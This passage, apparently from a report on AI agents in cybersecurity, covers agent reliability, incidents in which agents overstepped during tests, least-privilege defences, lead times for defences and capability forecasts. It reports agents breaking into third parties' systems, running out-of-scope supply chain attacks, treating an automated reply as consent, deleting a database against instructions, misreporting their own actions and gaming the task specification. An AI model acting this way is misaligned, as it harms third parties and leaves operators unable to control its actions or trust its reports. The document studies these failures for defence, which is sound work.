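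This isn't a division between criminals and states. The espionage group that CrowdStrike followed spread its attempts over more than 200 organisations in 14 countries, much as a criminal gang might. An operation can also combine the two kinds of work, with agents searching widely for a way in and skilled people taking over where stealth matters. Anthropic found signs of this in the 2025 campaign, where the attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams after the first break-in.

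## What can an unreliable agent do to the organisation that runs it?

An agent can leak its operator's data, corrupt the operator's records or shut down the operator's systems, even when nobody is attacking it. Weak agents mostly do this by mistake. Stronger agents can also take actions nobody authorised to complete a task, and in 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they reduce the risk only if the operator doesn't also give them much more power.

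### Harm without an attacker

Security teams protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Confidentiality means only the right people can see the data, integrity means nobody has wrongly changed it, and availability means people can use it when they need it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can damage all three even if nobody has tampered with it. Five researchers, including Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, sent the response to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March. They expected most other replies to deal with attacks and hidden backdoors.

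Their argument builds on the weaknesses that the Princeton group measured. An inconsistent agent enforces rules unevenly. The researchers give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. If the policy forbids the refund, a customer who asks twice has an 84% chance of getting it (1 − 0.4²) and needs no technical skill.

A brittle agent may refuse a request and then grant it when the customer words it differently. Most agents also can't tell when they are about to fail, so they don't pass those cases to staff. Nothing limits how bad a failure can be, so the same agent might return a result in the wrong format one day and delete the company's live database the next. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become an assumption that the others build on, which makes the original error hard to trace.

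The operator may be legally liable for an agent's errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information its chatbot had given a customer.

The submission uses results from before the group corrected its consistency measure, so it probably overstates how inconsistent agents were. Its argument still holds, because it only requires that agents sometimes fail while they have access to something valuable.

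An agent's mistakes are relevant to security because the security team usually decides which systems an agent can reach. This applies even to mistakes the accounts department would normally handle, such as a wrong baggage charge. If the security team considers only outside attackers, it may give a well-protected agent far more access than the agent's error rate justifies.

### Deleted and leaked data

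In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Nobody had attacked the agent. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the databases that agents use during development from live ones. This separation limits what an agent can destroy, even if the model it runs on is no more reliable.

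Leaks are harder to notice than a missing database. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for leaks in 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages. The AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore each built their own test software and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models. A fourth model judged whether the agent had done the task correctly and whether it had handled the data safely.

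Most runs went wrong in some way, even though no attacker took part. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 17% to 58% of the runs in Singapore and 15% to 35% of those in Korea were fully correct and fully safe.

Agents often completed the task but mishandled data in the same run. In one task, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed for the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. When Singapore ran this task, two of the models met every correctness requirement in all ten runs but broke at least one data rule in each. The third model broke no data rules, but a company that measured only whether customers got their answers would have ranked it last.

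One refund agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed them in a message to the customer and later reported that it had kept them secret. In a flight-booking task, an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's account of what it did and has to check the messages it sent and the records it changed.

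The scores also depended on the test software. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's system and 35% in Korea's. Some failures may have come from the language model that played the user, which occasionally invented information. A company can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own system will leak, but they are a reason to test it.

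An agent that stops early can look safe because it never reaches the sensitive data. Baek and colleagues excluded a data rule from the safety score whenever the agent hadn't got far enough to break it, and reported how often they did so. The same problem affects comparisons between generations of models, since a more capable agent gets further and has more opportunities to do harm.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

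An Australian case from August 2026 shows that an agent can do harm by succeeding at its task. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ABC News reported that someone's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

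The user got the classes, so the run would pass a simple test of capability. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The agent harmed the gym and the other customer, neither of whom had chosen to use it.

More capable agents have done this on a larger scale. METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their security test was scored. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training of new models for two weeks.

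Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left an outside supplier's test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April and that malicious software published by one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

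AISI had an incident of its own in late July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI made 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, aimed at real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that its test design had partly enabled this behaviour, although the agents' initiative still surprised the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

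All three organisations had set their agents cybersecurity challenges, so the incidents don't show how often an agent that answers customers or files invoices would attack a third party. But these organisations know more about AI agents than almost any company that buys them, and their precautions still failed. OpenAI now plans safeguards against severe cyber harm from its most capable models, whether caused by malicious users or by a model acting without authorisation.

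### Attack rates in AISI's simulations

AISI then measured how often agents overstep their authority, this time in a simulation that couldn't affect real systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install or build on.

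Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack, on software outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

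These rates are less precise than they look if the number of runs was small. With 48 runs per model, for example, 14 attacks would give Astra's 29.2% and three would give Sol's 6.3%. The true rate could then be from about 18% to 43% for Astra and from about 2% to 17% for Sol.

Completing an attack also takes both an attempt and the skill to carry it out, so GPT-5.5 may have completed none partly because it is less skilled. Another limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

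OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, which seems to contradict AISI's result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's figures of 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one per 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In some of the flagged cases, Astra used login details it had found to read private messages or turned off a safeguard on a live system. It also searched for login details more often than Sol did.

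Both results can be right because OpenAI's examples resemble ordinary office and software work, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to create situations in which a model might overstep. A company whose agent updates internal software should give more weight to OpenAI's figures, with some allowance for OpenAI's interest in selling the model. AISI's figures are more relevant to a company that uses an agent for security testing. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

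### Do fewer failures mean less risk?

If an agent's tasks and permissions stay the same, fewer failures generally mean less risk. Newer models broke the airline's rules less often in the Princeton tests, and an airline that switched to a newer model and changed nothing else would probably benefit.

But operators rarely change nothing else. The expected harm from a task depends on how often the agent fails, how severe the failures are and how much authority it has:

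expected harm = frequency × severity × authority

Here, authority is the value of what the agent can affect, and severity is the share of that value lost in a typical failure. Suppose the airline first lets its agent approve refunds of up to $200. A year later, a better model makes a tenth as many costly mistakes, so the airline raises the limit and lets the agent handle more customers.

| | First year | Second year |
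|---|---|---|
| Requests with a costly failure | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of the limit lost per failure | 50% | 50% |
| Refund limit | $200 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per request | $2 | $5 |
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $2,000 | $25,000 |

The agent has become ten times as reliable, but the airline loses more than twelve times as much per day. The airline could have kept the loss at $2 per request by raising the limit only to $2,000. The larger loss may still be worthwhile if the agent saves more than that in wages, but the airline should know that it is accepting a larger loss.

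Judging by the trends in METR's data, cutting an agent's failures tenfold takes between 13 and 39 months, depending on the doubling time and the model of how agents fail. An operator could therefore double the agent's authority every four to 12 months without raising the expected harm per task. But authority can grow much faster than that, since a manager can raise a refund limit 25-fold in an afternoon.

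It is unclear how much more authority organisations are giving their agents. The Princeton University submission warns that the gap between reliability and capability widens as people entrust agents with more consequential actions, but it doesn't measure how much authority agents receive. The mechanism is plausible, and a company can check for it by comparing its agents' current permissions with those of a year ago.

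Failures can also become more severe as an agent grows more capable, even if its permissions stay the same. A strong agent may find a stray password that a weaker one might not know how to use, and use it to reach a system nobody meant it to access. An operator who looks only at the agent's official permissions would then underestimate what it can affect.

An average can also hide the risk of a disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1,000, but only the first could bankrupt the airline. If an agent could cause a loss that the operator couldn't survive, the operator should limit the worst case even when the expected harm looks acceptable.

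### Limiting what the agent can reach

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced this joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

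Their main recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it write access to the whole file system. An employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the employee was not allowed to delete them himself. If the agent had been able to write only to the folders that updates need, it could not have deleted the logs, even after misjudging the request.

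The agencies also recommend using login credentials that expire when a job is finished and checking the agent's permissions at every request. An agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up can keep using access it should have lost. Agents also shouldn't be able to extend their own permissions.

Organisations need to limit the data an agent sees as well as the actions it can take. The refund agent in the Korea–Singapore tests could reveal the customer's risk flags because the database had returned them. If the database had instead returned only an instruction to send the case to a supervisor, the agent would have had no flags to reveal.

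Least privilege works only as long as the limits hold. The July incidents happened in tests that were supposed to contain the agents, and AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping. The agencies therefore want operators to test regularly whether an agent can get around its restrictions. They also recommend preventing the agent from writing to the logs that record its actions.

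### Undoing mistakes and asking for approval

A failure is less severe when the agent's actions can be undone. For example, the airline could delay each deletion by a day and keep backups that the agent can't reach. The Princeton researchers think that ways to undo an action are especially important in automation.

Reversing an agent's mistakes protects integrity and availability much better than confidentiality. A company can restore a record that the agent deleted, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential price to a customer. Messages that leave the organisation therefore need a check before the agent sends them.

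The agencies recommend that a person approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They stress that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

In AISI's simulation, Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, and Astra sometimes mistook an automated message for consent. An operator is safer if the software blocks an action that needs permission until a named employee approves it, because approval then doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a message.

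Requiring approval is practical only for a small share of actions. If the airline handles 10,000 requests a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing all of them would take 500 hours, while reviewing the riskiest 2% would take ten. Employees are also more likely to read what they approve when the queue is short.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve them together. But agents often repeat the same misreading on every attempt, so several copies of one model may all approve the same wrong refund. The agencies list dozens of other measures without ranking them or estimating how much harm each would prevent, so a company with a small budget has to set its own priorities. Limiting agents' permissions is a sensible place to start, because it helps against mistakes, overreach and outside attackers.

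### Testing again after every update

In later advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encourages organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and permissions from there. The joint guidance calls for continuous evaluation, so that an operator can also take autonomy away when an agent starts to fail.

The Princeton researchers recommend retesting agents regularly, since suppliers update models often and newer ones aren't always more reliable. They also want operators to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves the test environment, with higher minimums for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They suggest recording which kind of weakness caused each failure, as part of a reporting system like aviation's.

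Retesting finds common failures far more easily than rare ones. Suppose the airline runs 300 varied requests through each new model. If the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of requests, the airline has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model makes one in 1 of every 1,600 requests, roughly the rate of serious flags for Astra in OpenAI's figures, the chance falls to 17%. The airline would then need about 4,800 requests for a 95% chance.

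Even that assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. In one of the Korea–Singapore runs, an agent concluded it was in a demonstration environment and made up a flight reservation when the booking site didn't open. A test of realistic size will probably miss rare and severe failures, so operators have to control them mainly by limiting the agent's permissions, keeping its actions reversible and requiring approval.

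Organisations should also review an agent's existing permissions whenever they change the model. A company could replace GPT-5.5 with Astra without changing any settings, and the new agent might be able to do things with the same access that the old one could not.

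## How far ahead does a security plan have to look?

A security plan has to cover the time its slowest defence takes to build, plus the years that defence will be in use. A firewall rule needs almost no foresight, but a secure data centre takes years to build, and by the time it opens, the best agents may handle tasks tens or hundreds of times as long as those they handle today. Nobody can forecast capability well that far ahead, so planners should start early on defences that work against almost any attacker, and on preparations that make later decisions quicker to carry out.

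### What a defence faces once it is ready

A defence with a lead time of L months first faces the agents of L months from now. If time horizons double every D months, they will have grown in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Over a 24-month lead time, agents' time horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and 64-fold if they double every four. Over a one-month lead time they grow by less than 20%, so an organisation that can respond within a month can plan for roughly the agents it sees now.

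Longer horizons matter to a defender because they raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a hospital orders a monitoring system that takes 24 months to install. Once it is running, staff will shut the attacker out after half of all failed attempts. Today's agents succeed in 5% of attempts on the hospital's network, so against them the system would hold an attacker's overall chance of getting in, over repeated attempts, to about 10%.

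But the system will face the agents of two years from now. The table gives estimates of how well they would do under the half-life model of agent failure and under METR's shallower curve, with a β of 0.6.

| Doubling time | Model of failure | Success per attempt after 24 months | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's curve | 18% | 30% |
| 7 months | Half-life | 76% | 86% |
| 4 months | METR's curve | 39% | 56% |
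| 4 months | Half-life | 95% | 98% |

In every row, the attacker's chance of success is much higher than the 10% the hospital bought the system to achieve. In both models, that chance depends only on the task's length relative to the agent's horizon. To keep it at 10%, the hospital would have to make the break-in take a skilled person 11 or 64 times as long by the end of the same two years.

These figures assume that trends in software tasks carry over to break-ins and that attempts are independent. They show why lead time matters, but the range from 30% to 98% is too wide for the hospital to judge what the system is worth.

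If the hospital keeps the system for another five years, it also has to consider the agents of seven years from now. At a seven-month doubling time, the formula gives a factor of about 4,000, and nobody should base a purchase on that number. The hospital would do better to choose a system whose detection software it can replace every year, so that only the parts that are slow to change, such as the sensors and cabling, have to last.

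### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have reasoned about lead times in this way for more than a decade. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace today's public-key encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, because such a machine will break it. Systems that protect long-term secrets have to change even sooner. The usual statement of this argument is Mosca's inequality, by which an organisation is already too late if

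x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the move to new encryption takes, and z is the time until a capable quantum computer exists.

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for ten years, moving to quantum-safe encryption takes eight years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. Ten plus eight is 18, so the clinic is three years late. Records it sends between the fifth and eighth years will become readable while still sensitive. Eight years is a realistic figure. Eviden's *What is post-quantum cryptography?*, a page from an IT company that sells security services, cites a Cloud Security Alliance estimate of eight to nine years for a small to mid-size organisation.

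The secrecy period x matters because a spy can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. Most attacks by agents don't work like that, because an agent built in 2029 can't break into a network as it stood in 2026. The clinic therefore usually only has to check whether y is greater than z.

An intruder already inside a network is an exception, because they can leave a way in for a more capable agent to use later. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes US intelligence agencies' finding that Chinese state hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure to use in a future crisis. Finding and removing such intruders protects a network against future agents as well as present ones.

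Agents also differ from quantum computers in that no single machine marks their arrival. A cheap agent may already be able to break into an unpatched web server, while a well-guarded ministry may be safe from all agents for years. A planner therefore needs a separate z for each kind of attack.

### How long defences take to build

Installing a patch, a small correction to a program, may take only minutes, but a hospital may wait weeks for a chance to restart the system. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that downtime and restarts already prevent defenders from patching quickly. Lohn wants governments to fund live patching, which updates a program while it runs. A hospital that buys equipment with this feature can respond to later threats much faster, but it has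 to choose the equipment years before it needs to patch that quickly.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, suggest that organisations could also write and install their own patches for other companies' software instead of waiting for the supplier. They call this speculation and note that it raises questions about liability and whether the patches would be correct. A bad patch can itself cause the kind of outage that the defender was trying to prevent.

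Replacing old systems takes longer. The eight to nine years for new encryption are a rough guide, since that work also requires finding and changing old software across an organisation. How long it takes to rewrite programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of programming error, depends on how much code there is. Lohn expects AI to help clean up and restructure huge amounts of code, so these lead times may shrink as agents improve, but the organisation will still have to test the new version and train its staff.

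The most detailed argument about lead times concerns the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could protect its weights against the most capable states. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. "SL5" means Security Level 5, the highest on a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND wrote then that adequate protection could require investments "starting today".

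Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to switch to this level within six months of deciding to, so anything that takes longer to build has to be in place beforehand. Companies would keep the weights in shielded buildings with no connection to outside networks. The chips would keep data encrypted until the moment of computation, so that someone who took over the surrounding computer could not read it. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and customers can't add them after the design stage. They argue that having the option by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now".

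Their document is a first draft from a task force that exists to make this level of security possible, so its dates are goals rather than measured construction times. Ten months earlier, in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) aimed for three years or less, so the target date has held or slipped slightly. IFP, an American policy institute, also estimates that protection against the most capable states is years away.

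| Defence | Lead time | Growth in horizons, doubling every 7 months | Growth in horizons, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to Security Level 5 after full preparation | 6 months (goal) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Preparing for Security Level 5 from March 2026 to the end of 2028 | 33 months (goal) | 26 times | about 300 times |
| Moving a small or mid-size organisation to new encryption | 8 to 9 years | too long to estimate | too long to estimate |

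Under the task force's plan, companies prepare the buildings and chips early so that they can wait for better evidence before accepting the cost and inconvenience of running at Security Level 5. A company with neither would need to forecast the threat almost three years in advance.

### Agents that run a whole campaign

To estimate z, a planner has to say which capability she is worried about. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines a demanding one. A "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" could carry out a whole hacking campaign without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal groups or of state-linked hackers.

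The report sets the minimum at what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. Groups at this level have carried out major attacks, including the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Besides hacking, the agent would have to set up its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid shutdown and adapt its methods when defenders respond.

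Criminals who supply the servers and money themselves could use an agent that falls short of the full definition. Much of the harm could therefore come before any agent meets it. A fully autonomous agent would add a different danger, because the people who launched it might be unable to stop it.

For a rough date, Ee and colleagues use a 50% time horizon of one working month, which they put at 192 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there is log₂(192/h), where h is the horizon today. They apply this to two trends:

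- **Software tasks.** GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 34 months at seven months each, which gives late 2028.
- **Cyber tasks.** AISI's tests put the horizon at 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025. This trend needs 7.2 doublings, or 57 months at eight months each, which gives mid-2030.

If a campaign required a six-month horizon, reaching it would take another 2.6 doublings, which would move the dates to between 2030 and early 2032. Because growth is exponential, an error of this size in the target shifts the date by only about a year and a half, while an error in the doubling time shifts it by much more.

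Both inputs have changed since the original calculation. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and AISI has cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months. The table repeats the calculation with these figures. It also includes a version at 80% success, starting from the four hours that Naam read off METR's chart for Mythos Preview.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 192 hours reached |
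|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min in December 2025 (original) | 7 months | late 2028 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 (original) | 8 months | mid-2030 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 4.7 months | spring 2028 |
| Software, 16 h in March 2026 | 7 months | April 2028 |
| Software, 16 h in March 2026 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Software at 80% success, 4 h in March 2026 | 7 months | June 2029 |
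| Software at 80% success, 4 h in March 2026 | 4 months | January 2028 |

### Why these dates are not forecasts

The starting point is uncertain, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for the horizon on METR's tasks, and the horizon in real work may be far shorter. If agents' horizons against real networks were a tenth as long as in the tests, reaching 192 hours would take 3.3 more doublings, which would add 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

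The success rate a campaign requires is also unclear. A rate of 50% is more than enough for finding weaknesses, but copying files out of a monitored network may allow only one try. Requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the date in the table by eight months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one. A step that needs 99% could delay it by years.

The tests hardly cover some of the necessary skills. Ee and colleagues mention staying hidden for a long time, coordinating many agents and changing strategy against an active opponent. If an agent needs all of these, it won't be ready until the slowest-improving skill is good enough. That skill may be evasion, which barely improved in Irregular's tests. Ee and colleagues call their extrapolation a "suggestive sketch".

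Some of the danger may come earlier. An attacker can divide a long campaign among many short-lived agents, so no single agent may need a one-month horizon. Quicker attacks need even shorter horizons. According to figures collected in the report, attackers typically take about 48 minutes to move from the first computer they control to a second one, 11 hours to attempt to take over the system that manages user accounts, and four days to launch ransomware. These are elapsed times on ordinary networks, so they can't be compared exactly with METR's working hours. But a hospital worried about ransomware has no reason to delay its preparations until agents reach a 192-hour horizon.

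The date also depends on who the attacker is. The report estimates that the first such agent might need tens to hundreds of data-centre chips, which a state can obtain more easily than a small gang. It also estimates that models anyone can download are about three months behind the best ones, and that models that run on a single home graphics card will follow within six to 12 months. A hospital that mainly fears criminals may therefore have up to a year longer to prepare than a ministry that fears foreign intelligence services.

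The spread of dates is still useful for planning, even though no one knows when the agent will arrive. An organisation that starts building a defence at the end of 2026 will finish after five of the seven dates in the table if the work takes 24 months, but after only one if it takes six. If it needs the slower defence, it can't count on having time to wait.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses, and they may eventually gain more from them. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, accepts that AI could one day check every line of code and patch each weakness before anyone exploits it. But he thinks AI is currently strengthening attackers faster than defenders, so it is a mistake to expect the next few years to resemble that outcome.

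An example shows how both parts of his argument can be true. Suppose attackers start using a new model one month after its release, while the hospital takes 12 months to test and approve it for defence. Both sides get the same models, but the attackers always get them 11 months earlier. If horizons double every seven months, the attackers' agents have a horizon three times as long as the hospital's agents do. If horizons double every four months, it is almost seven times as long. If progress stopped, the hospital would catch up within 11 months.

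In this example, the hospital's disadvantage depends on how many doubling times its delay spans. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the hospital has to cut its delay from 11 months to about six just to avoid falling further behind. According to IFP, this is hard because defenders often need rigorous evaluation, approvals and broad coordination before they can use a new tool on critical systems, while attackers can use it at once.

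The computer worms of the early 2000s show how expensive such a period can be. A specialist who led a bank's response to Code Red, SQL Slammer and other worms writes in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, that good management and a strong security team made no difference, because the worms exploited insecure Microsoft software. He cites an estimate that they caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. The bank could not have fixed the underlying problem however early it had started, because suppliers control some of the defences that take longest to put in place.

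Other researchers doubt that anyone can say which side will gain. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI would change each one. For example, an attacker needs to succeed only once, but has to get through every layer of defence. Lohn concludes that the subject is "too multifaceted for a single answer". If AI makes all attacks and defences cheaper, defenders save more money because they already spend more, but attackers can afford to attack more often. Whether the defence gains therefore depends on whether we measure spending or damage.

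In his CSET brief, Lohn expects AI to favour defenders if it can do defensive work reliably and if defenders keep up with the discovery of new weaknesses. Defenders control the network, so they can slow down suspicious connections or require a person to confirm the deletion of important files. These delays take away much of a fast agent's advantage.

Withers thinks AI tends to favour defenders on the margin, because it lets them watch large networks continuously and respond as fast as an automated attack. But he describes three trends that could reverse this.

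The best models are becoming more expensive to run, which can favor attackers. Suppose thoroughly searching one program for weaknesses costs $200 in computing. A company with 5,000 programs would pay $1 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay $2,000. The attacker's advantage is smaller for widely used software, because the supplier can pay for one search and send the fix to every customer. It is greatest for programs a company has written for itself.

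Another is the automation of complete attacks. Sophisticated attacks now take months to prepare, which limits their use in a war or a crisis. If an agent could prepare them in days, states would have more reason to use them, and the other side would have less time to respond.

The third is unreliability. A defensive agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right blocks a legitimate user or admits an intruder about once a day. In a hospital, such an error might lock a doctor out of a patient's record. An attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage loses much less when his agent makes a mistake. Lohn therefore wants developers to earn more recognition for AI that performs simple tasks without errors, since defenders depend on such work more than attackers do.

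Withers gives these trends more space than the case for defenders because of their possible consequences, he explains, not because the evidence for them is stronger. His position and Lohn's are compatible with Lahav's. Lohn thinks defenders have the advantage only if they keep pace, and Lahav believes they are not keeping pace now. Lahav's company sells security services to AI developers, so it benefits if readers share his concern, and there is no measure of defensive capability comparable to AISI's time horizons for attack. His claim that defenders are falling behind is therefore plausible but unproven. A planner can still measure the delay in her own organisation and act on that.

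### Can existing programmes adapt?

The lead-time problem is most severe for projects that last decades. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States can't preserve its security just by completing its current defence programme, because officials designed it before capable AI existed. They write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, but their argument covers national defence as a whole.

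They argue that defence planners have relied on the science available to an adversary advancing slowly enough for weapons building to keep up. AI is speeding up that science. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the navy expects to use this class until late in the century. Even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade.

Their best evidence is how badly past trends predicted recent advances. In a regular competition to predict protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. They calculate that at that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

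This shows that a plan can become outdated long before its completion date. It doesn't show that AI will defeat any particular submarine or warhead, and Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority. They ask for a large new computing facility for the national laboratories, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Forecasting failures also make it harder to say which new weapon or defence would still be useful in 2040.

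For that reason, their advice to become more adaptable is more convincing than their claim that security will fail on the present course. They recommend keeping many ways to respond to an attack, so that a single breakthrough could not remove them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. A hospital can apply the same idea at little risk by avoiding contracts that tie it to one security product for ten years.

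### What to start early and what to leave

An organisation can delay a defence if it can decide on and build it in less time than the warning it will get. That warning may be no longer than the gap between two generations of models, as it was on AISI's Zero Energy range. A hospital might cope with such a jump if it can respond in a month, but not if it needs two years.

Work on protecting model weights needs to start early, at least for the buildings and chips. So does the move to quantum-resistant encryption, because the harm to long-term secrets begins before there is a quantum computer that can break current encryption. Organisations should also start early on replacing equipment that nobody can patch, beginning with whatever an attacker can reach from the internet.

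The safest of these early investments are those whose value depends least on a forecast. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up 800 gigabytes and the connection can carry only ten kilobytes per second, copying them out takes about two and a half years, regardless of the attacker's skill. Lohn's preferred example is provable security, in which developers prove mathematically that their software has certain protections. A better agent can't break a correct proof, but it may find a way around the part that the proof covers. Only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs today, so extending them to critical systems is another long project.

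Other early steps help the hospital respond faster later. It can keep a list of its software, arrange in advance who may approve an emergency patch, and practise disconnecting a ward from the network. Lohn recommends such exercises in case an AI system suddenly finds many new weaknesses. The exercises take weeks to prepare and would also be useful against human attackers.

The hospital can wait to see which attacks arrive before choosing its detection software, firewall rules and limits on suspicious connections. It can change these quickly, and a product chosen now for the agents of 2029 would probably be out of date before they appeared. But waiting only works if staff have the time and authority to make the changes. If a committee takes six months to approve each new firewall rule, the hospital has to plan those rules six months ahead.

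## How should a plan deal with uncertain forecasts?

Suppose a planner can start building a defence now or later. She should start now if the chance of suffering an attack before the later defence would be ready is greater than the defence's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. She can often apply this rule without an exact forecast, which is useful because forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Some measures are worth buying whatever the forecast. For the rest, she can agree in advance which test results will make her act. AI developers have made similar commitments, but they can rewrite them, and in 2026 their warnings gave other organisations only months to prepare.

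### How accurate have forecasts been?

Four groups have published forecasts that we can now check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. It now also surveys a standing panel about AI. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Most of them were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

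| Source | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | happened in July 2025 |
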